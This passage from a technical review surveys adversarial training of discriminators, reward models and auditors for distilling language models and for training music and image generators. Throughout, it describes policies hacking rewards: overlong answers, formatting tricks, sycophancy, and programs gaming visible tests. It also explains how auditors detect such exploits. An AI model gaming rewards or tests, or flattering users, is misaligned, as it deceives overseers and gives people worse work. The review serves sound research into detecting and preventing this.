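2. The discriminator scores them, and a policy-gradient update makes the answers with above-average scores more likely.
3. The discriminator trains on eight pairs, each made of the teacher's answer and one of the student's.

The update uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The update also includes a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001.

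To measure quality, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt, then marked that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The score is the student's mark as a percentage of the two marks combined, so 50 means the student did as well as GPT-4o. The table gives results for prompts from the same source as the training data. The teacher scored 51.7 on these prompts and averaged 329 tokens per answer.

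| Student | Before distillation | Fine-tuning only | GAD | Average length with GAD (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 395 |

On three test sets from other sources, fine-tuning helped little and sometimes made the students worse, while GAD improved every student. Human annotators compared three of the students with their earlier versions. In almost every comparison, the GAD student won more than 50% of the time and lost less than 30%.

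The 7B Qwen student scored 50.8 with both warm-ups, 49.7 without its own, and 49.0 without the discriminator's, which is slightly worse than fine-tuning alone. Ye and colleagues suggest that a discriminator recognises an unprepared student's output too easily, and that an unprepared discriminator gives too little useful feedback. *TAD* (2026), which applies a similar method to robot policies, has no separate warm-up for the discriminator.

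Replacing the paired loss with the standard GAN loss lowered the 3B Qwen student's score from 48.9 to 47.9. A discriminator more than twice the student's size lowered it to 47.8. Larger discriminators had made the images from GANs more varied, but these scores measure only quality.

### The same student against a frozen discriminator

Ye and colleagues also tried freezing the discriminator. They first trained it for two passes on answers from the student as it was after fine-tuning, then froze it and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps the student began to write very long answers, up to 1,300 tokens, or about four times the teacher's average. The co-trained version showed no sign of this, and they describe it as stable over thousands of steps. (The standard recipe has about 2,400 steps, a third of them warm-up.)

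Yu and colleagues had found a milder form of the problem in SeqGAN. When they updated the generator many times for each round of discriminator training, the discriminator's signal gradually became misleading. Updating the discriminator more often made training stable.

The student may have learned to write long answers because the fine-tuned students' answers to these prompts were slightly shorter than the teacher's. A discriminator trained only on such answers could learn to treat length as a sign of the teacher, and its training data would include no 1,300-token answers labelled as the student's. A co-trained discriminator would be trained on many of them as soon as the student began to write them.

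However, the experiment changes both whether the discriminator keeps training and how many versions of the student it learns from. The frozen discriminator had learned from only one version, while the co-trained one learned from hundreds. Christiano and colleagues' frozen reward model for Atari games had the same limitation. Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward model did not, but new agents still exploited it in some games. The equivalent test would be to freeze the discriminator at the end of a GAD run and train a new student against it. That student might train for more than 300 steps before it exploits the discriminator.

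The way Ye and colleagues chose their final models also makes GAD look more stable. They saved a version every 50 steps and kept the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers were of acceptable length, so the results exclude any version that wrote overly long answers. Even the chosen students wrote answers 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's. In principle, a co-trained discriminator should penalise any consistent difference in length, because it can use that difference to tell the student from the teacher.

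### Checking the improvement without GPT-4o

GPT-4o may have rewarded some of that extra length. The human comparisons make it unlikely that length explains everything, but later results were less favourable to GAD. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on smaller students with other judges. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the 3B Qwen student trained with GAD had a higher average score than the fine-tuned one (56.4 against 55.7) but beat the reference answer less often (50.1% of the time against 54.7%).

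Cui and colleagues also used tests that a program can mark. On Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the accuracy of a 1.5B Qwen student fell from 46.4% before distillation to 39.8% after fine-tuning and 44.0% after GAD. This was a hard test because only 3.4% of the training prompts were about mathematics. When they trained the same student on 30,000 mathematics problems instead, its accuracy on another test rose from 11.4% to 14.0% with fine-tuning and 15.1% with GAD. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions, GAD scored 1.4 points higher than fine-tuning for the 3B student and 0.2 points lower for the 1.5B one.

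### Keeping old answers in the discriminator's training

A discriminator trained alongside the student can forget how to detect errors the student has stopped making, as happens in image GANs whose generators cycle between digits. If a student that invents facts switches to unhelpful refusals, invented facts disappear from the discriminator's training data, and the discriminator may fail to penalize them if the student later returns to them.

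An early remedy came from eye-tracking work at Apple. In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) trained a network to make computer-generated pictures of eyes look real. They kept a buffer of the network's earlier pictures and drew half of the generated pictures in each discriminator batch from it. Without the buffer, the pictures had obvious artefacts around the corners of the eyes. A program trained on them to estimate where a person is looking was off by 12.2 degrees on average, compared with 7.8 degrees with the buffer. Kostrikov and colleagues similarly trained their discriminator for simulated robots on the behaviour of earlier policies.

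*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi et al., 2026) added such a buffer to GAD. The buffer holds the latest 4,096 comparisons, each with its prompt, the teacher's answer and the student's answer. Half of every discriminator batch comes from the buffer and half is new. The batch stays the same size, so the discriminator needs no extra training. The student still learns only from its latest answers.

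The pool covers only 16 of the 748 training steps. It can smooth out sudden changes, but it no longer holds examples of a failure from a hundred steps earlier. Wolf and colleagues, by contrast, kept the comparisons from every round when they retrained reward models.

The pool also changes what the discriminator's score means. The optimal score for an answer is the logarithm of its density ratio, plus a constant for each prompt. The ratio's denominator is the answer's probability among all the student answers in the batch, old and new. Ma and colleagues give an example with two kinds of answer. Suppose the teacher gives a correct answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, while the student currently does the reverse. With new answers only, the correct answer scores higher by

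log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16 ≈ 2.77

If the pool contains correct and wrong answers equally often, the student answers in the mixed batch are 35% correct and 65% wrong. The gap shrinks to

log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) ≈ 2.01

Ma and colleagues see this as the benefit of the pool, because the reward reacts less to one version of the student. In this example, though, the pool would not change the student's training. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so gaps of 2.77 and 2.01 produce the same update. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, the pool matters only if it changes the order of the scores or their relative spacing.

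Old answers can also make the student overshoot the teacher's proportion of correct answers. Suppose the student now matches the teacher, with 80% correct answers, while the pool is still only 50% correct. An optimal discriminator trained only on new answers would score correct and incorrect answers equally. With the pool, the student answers in the batch are 65% correct, so correct answers still score 0.77 higher than incorrect ones. The student's share of correct answers therefore rises past 80% until the pool catches up, which shouldn't take long because the pool covers only 16 steps. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate if it removes more noise than it adds bias, but they assume that this condition holds.

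They tested the method on two students with three AI judges. The table gives average scores over four test sets, on the same scale as before.

| Student | Judge | Fine-tuning only | GAD | GAD with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
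| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The pool raised scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average, with gains in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set. These 24 results are not independent, because the judges marked the same answers.

The table also bears on Caccia and colleagues' objection to text GANs. Ye and colleagues tested their students at a temperature of 0.8, so fine-tuning might have caught up at a lower one. Ma and colleagues tested every model at a temperature of zero, where it always chooses its most likely next token. GAD still did better than fine-tuning, by 0.1 to 2.4 points. These scores don't measure variety, and a toy experiment by Ye and colleagues gives some reason to expect GAD to reduce it. Their GAD student concentrated on the parts of the teacher's distribution that it could reproduce, while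 the fine-tuned student spread itself over the whole range.

### Students that improve without matching the teacher

Before each update, Ma and colleagues measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above a new answer from the student. In one run of ordinary GAD, this accuracy fell below 50% six times, so at those points the discriminator usually scored the latest student's answer above the teacher's. With the pool, accuracy fell below 50% only once, and its lowest value rose from 41% to 46%. But six dips in 748 updates are too few to explain much of the difference in quality.

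The average accuracy matters more. It was 89% for ordinary GAD and 90% with the pool, whereas a student that matched the teacher would bring it down to 50%. If a discriminator picks the teacher's answer correctly in a fraction a of pairs, at least

1 − √(2(1 − a))

of the student's probability would have to move to match the teacher. For 89% this comes to a little over half. Memorisation may account for some of the accuracy, because the discriminator trains on the same teacher answers in every pass. Even so, these students were probably far from the equilibrium that GAN theory describes, and they improved anyway. To be useful, the reward only had to rank the student's own answers in roughly the right order.

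A discriminator can be good at recognising the teacher's answers without ranking the student's answers well. Cui and colleagues prove that, for a given average score, the paired loss is lowest when all the student's answers to a prompt get the same score. For example, if the teacher's answer scores 2, the average loss is 0.127 when two student answers both score 0, but 0.181 when they score 1 and −1. The loss therefore favours equal scores, and GRPO then magnifies whatever small differences remain, including noise. In a full GAD run, the scores in about 8.5% of the groups of eight answers had a spread of less than 15% of the overall standard deviation. The discriminator in *KlaskTron-IL* had a similar weakness.

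Their remedy adds a penalty that pulls each group's scores towards the spacing of a bell curve, then enlarges the bigger differences before the GRPO update. It raised the 3B Qwen student's score from 48.4 to 50.2 on prompts like those in training. The 1.5B student's average answer shrank from 396 tokens to 336, close to the teacher's 329, and its accuracy on Math500 rose to 49.6%, above its level before distillation. Noisy rewards may therefore have caused much of GAD's extra length. One risk is that the penalty also spreads out the scores of equally good answers.

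### Rivals that ask the teacher to grade

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the discriminator with an AI judge, GPT-5.2. For each prompt, the judge compares four of its own answers with the student's eight and writes a rubric of 4 to 12 weighted yes-or-no criteria. It then checks each student answer against these criteria without being told which model wrote it. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

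They trained a 4B Qwen3 student on mathematics problems with this reward, with GAD, and with a single overall score from GPT-5.2. The table gives accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with thinking mode off and on.

| Reward | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 24.2% | 70.4% |
| GAD's discriminator | 27.5% | 70.7% |
| Single mark from GPT-5.2 | 62.5% | 72.5% |
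| Rubric | 65.0% | 75.4% |

With thinking off, GAD gained about 3 points and the rubric about 41. A single mark from GPT-5.2, without a rubric, still gained 38, so most of the advantage over GAD came from having GPT-5.2 grade the answers. GPT-5.2 can often determine whether a solution is correct, while GAD's discriminator has to learn correctness from pairs of answers, which may be easier to separate by style. On tests of science, medicine and instruction-following with thinking off, the rubric beat GAD by less than 1.5 points.

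Hong and colleagues suggest that GAD did badly because the student started so far from the teacher that the discriminator easily told them apart and its scores stopped distinguishing one student answer from another. This explanation fits the flat scores Cui and colleagues found. It does not fully explain the results with thinking on, where the student started much closer to the teacher's 80.8% and GAD still gained the least.

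The student models also exploited the rubrics. In fewer than 2% of answers, mostly early in training, they scored highly by using formatting tricks or keywords without really solving the problem. Hong and colleagues limited the benefit of these tricks by heavily weighting a criterion about the final answer. The rubric method also has to call GPT-5.2 throughout training, at an estimated cost of about $1,500 for a full run, whereas GAD uses only stored answers.

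## Music and image models that add a discriminator to another reward

In GAD, the discriminator's score was the student's only reward, because the aim was to imitate the teacher. Other models have a task besides imitation, such as fitting chords to a melody or drawing what a prompt describes, and a separate reward measures how well they do it. A policy can game that reward with outputs that no musician or artist would produce. Adding a discriminator's score to the task reward also rewards the policy for realistic outputs.

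### Chords for a live melody

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a policy to accompany a musician in real time. The policy chooses a chord for every sixteenth note before it receives the melody note that the chord has to fit. It first learned to predict the chords in about 23,000 pop and folk pieces. Written music contains no wrong notes or recoveries from them, so a policy trained only on it performs poorly with a live partner. Wu and colleagues therefore continued training with reinforcement learning.

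The task reward came from frozen models that scored how well a whole chord sequence fit its melody. Some compared a vector for the melody with a vector for the chords. Others, trained on real pairs and random re-pairings, estimated whether the melody and chords belonged together. Fixed rules subtracted points for invalid output, long silences, stopping early, and playing the same chord more than four times in a row.

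Policies trained this way settled on a few simple chords that fit almost anything. One musician complained that ReaLchords, an earlier system with the same kind of reward, "just keeps giving me the same two chords". The rule against repetition allows a policy to alternate between two chords.

Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that learns to distinguish the chords of real songs from those the policy generates. The discriminator receives only the chords, not the melody. The policy receives GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), on top of the task reward and the penalties. It receives this reward only once per sequence, so it has no incentive to prolong its output as GAIL's robots did. The discriminator can also easily recognise a monotonous sequence, because the repetition is within the sequence rather than across many separate outputs.

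### Updating the discriminator only when the policy is ahead

Wu and colleagues update the discriminator in two phases to keep it from getting too far ahead of the policy or changing the reward too often. For the first 200 policy updates, they update the discriminator once after every five policy updates. For the remaining 800, they update it only if the policy's average discriminator reward over the last three policy updates is above 1.0.

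If all sequences score the same, a reward of 1.0 corresponds to D = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. An optimal discriminator would give a perfect policy D = 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.69. The discriminator therefore stays frozen in the second phase until it rates the policy's chords as more likely real than not.

In the run that Wu and colleagues describe, the discriminator received 40 updates in the first phase and only 27 in the second. It was frozen for most of training, like the reward models that Wolf and colleagues retrained between rounds. Wolf and colleagues followed a fixed schedule, whereas Wu and colleagues update the discriminator after an unusually high score, which may be a sign of exploitation.

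### Results in simulation and with musicians

In simulation, the policies accompanied melodies from the same collections as the training data and from Wikifonia, a collection left out of training. Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the current chord. Variety is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct patterns a set of sequences contains.

| Chords from | Harmony, familiar collections | Variety, familiar collections | Harmony, Wikifonia | Variety, Wikifonia |
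|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Task reward and penalties | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| The same with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator brought variety close to that of the original songs without reducing harmony. This result held on average over three training runs and when GRPO replaced PPO. The variety score uses features from one of the reward models, so it isn't fully independent of the training.

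Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems without knowing which was which. They gave the system with the discriminator the highest average ratings for matching the melody, adapting quickly and leaving them in control. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and control. However, ReaLchords had also learned from fewer songs and lacked a bonus for random choices. The musicians did not try the otherwise identical system without a discriminator, so the simulations are better evidence of what the discriminator contributed.

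In further simulations, doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward cut harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 without increasing variety. Giving the discriminator the melody as well as the chords reduced variety to 23.5 and harmony to 0.467, lower than the harmony score with no discriminator. Wu and colleagues suspect that the discriminator memorised particular pairings of melody and chords.

Removing the rule-based penalties caused the policy to produce invalid sequences, even though a discriminator should easily detect them. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output fixed most of the damage. The policy therefore still needed simple explicit rules alongside the discriminator.

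### Reference images in place of photographs

*AdaNAT* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared frozen and co-trained rewards for a policy that chose the settings of a frozen image generator. With FID as the reward, FID improved but many images were distorted or blurred. A frozen model of human preferences led to better images, but with less varied poses and compositions. A discriminator trained on real images alongside the policy gave both quality and variety, though this comparison is based on looking at samples.

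Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, applied the idea to Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image model. Their baseline, Flow-GRPO, trains the generator against a frozen reward. One reward was PickScore, a model that predicts which image people will prefer. Another was how accurately a text-recognition (OCR) program could read the words the prompt asked for. Flow-GRPO raised both scores, but human evaluators found its images worse than the original model's in some respects, including image quality under both rewards.

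PickScore also gave low scores to many good images. Mao and colleagues therefore retrained its last two vision layers as a discriminator, with reference images as positive examples and the generator's images as negative ones. As in the music system, a high score triggers retraining, which here starts when the generated images score higher on average than the references. Another image generator, Qwen-Image, made eight reference images for each prompt.

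The new method raised PickScore from the original model's 21.70 to 22.78, almost matching Flow-GRPO's 22.82. Human raters preferred its image quality to Flow-GRPO's 70% of the time.

An OCR program can't be retrained as a discriminator, so Mao and colleagues combined its score with a frozen measure of similarity to the reference images. Text accuracy was 91%, the same as with Flow-GRPO, and evaluators preferred the new images for aesthetics 85.3% of the time. The result shows the value of good reference images but is not evidence for co-training, because the whole reward stayed fixed during training.

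Some of the original biases remained. Compared with Stable Diffusion 3 before training, the PickScore version won 72.6% of comparisons on aesthetics but lost some image quality. The OCR version won 77.6% on matching the prompt but did slightly worse on aesthetics.

To avoid such biases, Mao and colleagues replaced the preference model with DINOv2, a vision foundation model. DINOv2 learned general visual features from a very large collection of images, so it captures far more than the attributes that raise a preference score. They froze DINOv2 and trained only a small classifier on its features. The classifier scores the whole image to assess composition and randomly chosen patches to assess texture and detail.

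With this discriminator as the only reward, the generator improved on the original model in aesthetics, quality and matching the prompt, winning 72.4% of the comparisons on aesthetics. It also beat a version of Flow-GRPO whose reward was a fixed similarity between DINO features, winning 75.2% of the comparisons on aesthetics and 66.3% on quality. Both rewards use DINO features, so the difference can't come from the features alone.

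### Combining a discriminator with a frozen preference model

*FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the combination more directly on another image generator, FLUX. The discriminator learned from 13,000 images made by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the frozen reward was the preference model HPSv3. The generator learned from the gradients of both evaluators.

| Reward | Following the prompt (UniGenBench) | HPSv3 score |
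|---|---|---|
| Frozen HPSv3 | 58.5 | 12.21 |
| Co-trained discriminator | 62.2 | 10.82 |
| Both | 60.9 | 12.94 |

Adding the discriminator to HPSv3 improved both the prompt score and the HPSv3 score, but the generator still followed prompts less well than with the discriminator alone. With a policy-gradient method, adding the discriminator raised the prompt score from 61.3 to 64.3 but lowered the HPSv3 score from 12.56 to 11.75. Some of the higher HPSv3 score without the discriminator may therefore have come from exploiting HPSv3.

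The same experiments included a reward model trained to prefer the Gemini images and then frozen. When the generator was trained against this model, its prompt score fell from 59.8 after 50 steps to 58.0 after 400. With a discriminator that kept learning from the same 13,000 images, the score was 62.2 after 400 steps. The policy-gradient version of co-training without HPSv3 collapsed after about 450 steps, while the version that used the discriminator's gradient was still improving at 2,000.

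### A frozen detector for artefacts

Developers can train an evaluator to detect a particular flaw instead of comparing images with a reference collection. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with four rewards: a preference model called HPS, an object detector, a language model that checks images against their prompts, and HPS combined with the object detector. All four led to high-scoring images with unrealistic artefacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. HPS also encouraged garish colours.

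To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with artefacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance, and an aesthetic model did so in only 42%. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, because it still recognises a deformed racket as a racket.

Their remedy, ArtifactReward, needed only about 200 example images. It prompts a vision-language model to answer whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of "no" as a reward. An automatic search refined the wording of the question, and the finished evaluator scored the clean image higher in 80% of pairs. The table shows how adding this reward changed the larger Janus-Pro model, as judged by GPT-4o.

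| Training reward | Realism without ArtifactReward | Realism with it | Aesthetics without it | Aesthetics with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Object detector | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Prompt checker | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The original model scored 0.55 for both. Training it with HPS alone made its images less realistic, but ArtifactReward raised their realism above the original level. Aesthetics fell most where HPS was part of the reward, probably because GPT-4o also rates saturated colours highly.

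ArtifactReward stays frozen during training, so a generator could eventually find artefacts that it misses. *RealGen* (2025) uses a similar reward, built from detectors of AI-generated images, and checks for this problem by scoring the results with two evaluators not used in training. Its images scored well on both. This check can reveal exploitation of the training detectors, but not a weakness that the detectors and both evaluators share.

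### Anchoring to data or to a reference model

A discriminator and a KL penalty can have almost the same mathematical effect. Suppose the discriminator is optimal, and training adds λ times its log-odds, log(p/q), to a task reward r. The policy then maximises

E_q[r(x)] − λ · KL(q ‖ p)

This is the usual objective with a KL penalty, but with the data distribution p in place of the reference model. The same substitution gives the formula for the best policy. GAIL's formula instead penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit, so a large enough gain in task reward outweighs any loss of realism.

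The choice of anchor matters most where the reference model and the data differ. Suppose a trick makes up 1% of the reference model's outputs but only 0.01% of the data, and its task reward exceeds every other output's by five times the penalty's weight. The best policy then uses the trick 60% of the time with a KL penalty to the reference model, but 1.5% of the time with the data as the anchor.

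A KL penalty also keeps the policy close to the reference model's weaknesses. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that the penalty slows learning and discourages good outputs that the reference model rarely or never produces. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty to Flow-GRPO limited the PickScore to 21.84, barely above the original 21.70. *iADD* (2026) found that a KL penalty reduced reward hacking but that its own method performed better without one.

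The reference may even be worse than the model people use. Image generators usually run with guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns that a penalty measured against the unguided model can pull training towards poor images, so it uses the guided model as the reference. He et al. update the reference periodically and penalise only the roughly 10% of samples whose reward looks least trustworthy.

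Wu and colleagues report that a KL penalty was not enough to keep their chords varied. But they set its weight to only 0.001, so their result is weak evidence about stronger penalties.

A policy can also be anchored to data without a discriminator. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes DDRL, a method that penalises KL(p ‖ q), the divergence in the opposite direction. This penalty grows when the policy rarely produces outputs that are common in the data. The survey reports that DDRL's developers tested it using more than a million GPU hours.

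Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *SHIFT* that ordinary fine-tuning on real video clips made a video generator's output nearly static, even though the clips were full of movement. A standard measure of motion fell from 4.39 to 2.69. Their own method combines this fine-tuning with rewards from discriminators that assess only motion. With the discriminators frozen, the motion measure was 4.14 and the videos looked worse than the original model's. Retraining the discriminators raised motion to 4.35 and brought appearance almost back to its original level. The method therefore helped mostly by preventing the damage from ordinary fine-tuning rather than by improving on the original model.

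### When the best output is unlike the data

In the example above, the output that makes up 0.01% of the data was a trick. The calculation would be the same for a brilliant idea few people had thought of, so the policy would use that only 1.5% of the time too.

Anchoring a policy to the data does little harm while the data are clearly better than the policy's outputs. The original songs scored 0.727 for harmony and the best policy scored 0.497, so moving towards the songs mostly improved the outputs. But a discriminator trained on pop and folk music would discourage an unusual chord progression even if it suited the melody. One musician liked that the policy without reinforcement learning "sometimes" tried novel progressions, although its chords often didn't match.

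This drawback grows as the policy's images approach the quality of its references. Mao and colleagues treat a higher average score for generated images than for reference images as a sign of reward hacking. If the generated images were in fact better than Qwen-Image's, this rule would train the reward model to prefer the worse ones. The discriminator's only standard of quality is its references. For example, when Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references in another experiment, the generator learned to draw anime.

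Better references can raise this limit, but the policy must also be able to reach it. After training on Gemini's images, FLUX scored 52.9 for rendering text, up from 32.2 but far below Qwen-Image's 76.1. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to abilities FLUX did not acquire in its original training.

ArtifactReward leaves more room for originality because its question is about artefacts and explicitly excludes deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements. A generator can therefore produce images unlike existing ones without losing reward, as long as the vision-language model correctly distinguishes intended oddities from mistakes.

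## Reward models and AI judges hardened against the policies they score

A reward model trained on human preferences has no real songs or teacher's answers to compare with a policy's outputs. To train it against the policy's latest exploits, developers need another way to identify bad answers that score highly. Several recent projects label such answers automatically instead of collecting new human comparisons.

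### Disagreement between two reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to attack a reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to decide which answers are bad. In the controlled experiments, both reward models learned from the same comparisons in a different order. The attacker's reward is

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y)

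if the target model's score R₁ is above the starting policy's average for that prompt, and much lower otherwise. R₂ is the second model's score. Both scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ.

This weighted difference is a useful sign of low quality only when it is large. Among ordinary answers it had almost no correlation with a gold reward model's score (−0.05), but among the attacker's answers the correlation was −0.70. Bukharin and colleagues therefore kept only answers with an unusually large difference. They paired each with an ordinary answer that scored above average and labelled the ordinary answer as better. They then added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked.

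The attack also worked on large published reward models. Human annotators confirmed that the attacker's answer was worse in 79% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model. One model gave high scores to answers with gibberish in the middle, and another to answers without punctuation. These weaknesses mostly did not carry over from one model to another.

Policies trained against the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. In the controlled experiments, their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. Total compute rose from 224 to 672 GPU hours. Adding more than about 1,000 attack examples made the policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the examples being too similar. The attacker had apparently come to produce a narrow range of examples, as many GAN generators do.

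Adv-RM also tends to miss errors that the target and the second model share, because training steers the attacker away from them. With λ = 10, the attacker's reward is 12 for an answer that the target scores at 2 and the second model at −1, but −18 for an answer that both models wrongly score at 2. Models trained on the same comparisons probably share many errors.

### A hacker and an auditor

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) kept the reward model frozen and trained a separate classifier, the auditor, to detect undeserved scores. Its opponent, the hacker, is a language model rewarded for high scores from both the reward model and the auditor. The auditor's score, A, is its estimate of whether an answer is genuinely good, based on the reward model's internal activations rather than the answer's text.

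The auditor's good examples are the answers people preferred in the original data, after a check against task-specific measures. To find bad examples, the researchers give each of the hacker's answers a suspicion score:

S = (1 − C) · G

G is the amount by which the reward for the hacker's answer exceeds the reward for the preferred answer, divided by the gap in reward between the preferred and rejected answers. C is 1 if the hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same direction in the activations as the preferred answer does, and 0 if the two directions are unrelated. Suppose the rejected answer scores 0, the preferred answer 1 and the hacker's answer 3, so that G is 2. If C is 0.9, S is 0.2, but if C is 0.1, S is 1.8 and the hacker's answer is probably an exploit.

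Several stabilisers resemble those used for GANs. During a 200-step warm-up, the auditor gets one update for every five the hacker gets. After that, it gets an update only when its average rating of recent hacker answers exceeds 0.5, a rule much like the one for the live-chord discriminator. It also trains on a buffer of up to 1,000 earlier answers that it still misclassifies. Removing the warm-up raised the share of programs that gamed their tests in the final evaluation from 18.4% to 25.5%, and cutting the buffer to a quarter of its size raised it to 25.0%.

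Once this game ends, the researchers freeze the auditor and train the actual policy with a reward of

R · A^γ

With γ = 2, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one rated 0.21 keeps 4%. Those were the average ratings of genuine answers and exploits, respectively, in one test. The formula requires positive rewards, because shrinking a negative reward towards zero would increase it.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees.

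| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Programs that game visible tests | Programs that pass hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Frozen reward model with auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

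Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to the auditor checking answers throughout training, whereas a policy can eventually get around a reward model retrained once. But the auditor is also frozen at that stage, so a likelier explanation is that it had already trained against many versions of a hacker that was learning to evade it. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari reward models, some of which failed once frozen, had trained only alongside ordinary agents.

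An auditor detects mainly the kinds of exploit that its hacker produced. Auditors trained on either sycophancy or padded answers detected the other kind fairly well, ranking a genuine answer above an exploit 75% to 77% of the time. When either the training or the test involved code, the rate fell to between 55% and 62%, where 50% is chance.

Removing C from the suspicion score lowered this detection rate only from 82% to 78%, so the labels depend mostly on G. But a high G means only that an answer scored above the one people preferred, which a truly better answer would also do. The detection test took its genuine answers from the human-preferred set, so it does not measure how often the auditor penalises better answers.

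### Damaging good answers on purpose

A label is easier to trust when the training program starts with a good answer and damages it. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, did this without a learned generator. Their program misspells or deletes words, swaps tokens in the direction that raises the score, or inserts an unrelated sentence. It also slightly perturbs the numbers that represent each word inside the reward model. An edited answer should not outscore the original, so for the text edits the reward model's loss includes a penalty proportional to

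max(0, r(edited) − r(original))²

With all these methods combined, an attacker making random edits to characters and words needed an average of 276 steps, up from 98, to get a rejected answer scored above the chosen one. Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others. Word swaps proposed by another language model still succeeded 97% of the time against the combined defence, though the attacker could test over 100,000 candidates.

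Tamber and colleagues then used hardened reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B. The most strongly hardened one had a higher loss on held-out comparisons, the usual measure of quality, than the ordinary reward model. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, its policies still beat those trained with the ordinary model, winning 46.5% of comparisons and losing 42.5% with a weak KL penalty, and winning 45.8% and losing 38.9% with a stronger one. Medium hardening, which lowered the held-out loss, did about equally well. A small loss of accuracy on ordinary answers can therefore be worth accepting if it makes the reward model harder to exploit.

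A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a generator to introduce errors into correct steps of mathematical solutions. A program decides whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing its numbers, names and operations with a reference solution. The generator earns 1 for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the reward model catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct.

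Unlike a GAN's discriminator, this reward model is not trained to reject the generator's good outputs, because the program labels correct steps as correct. The program could still mislabel a valid step that looks different from the reference solution.

Juneja and colleagues train the reward model on outputs from past generators as well as the current one, so that it doesn't forget old errors. They also replace the usual gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which damps the kind of circling seen in the two-parameter GAN. When they removed this gradient change and a bonus for varied outputs, the accuracy of a model guided by the reward model fell from 85.2% to 78.4%.

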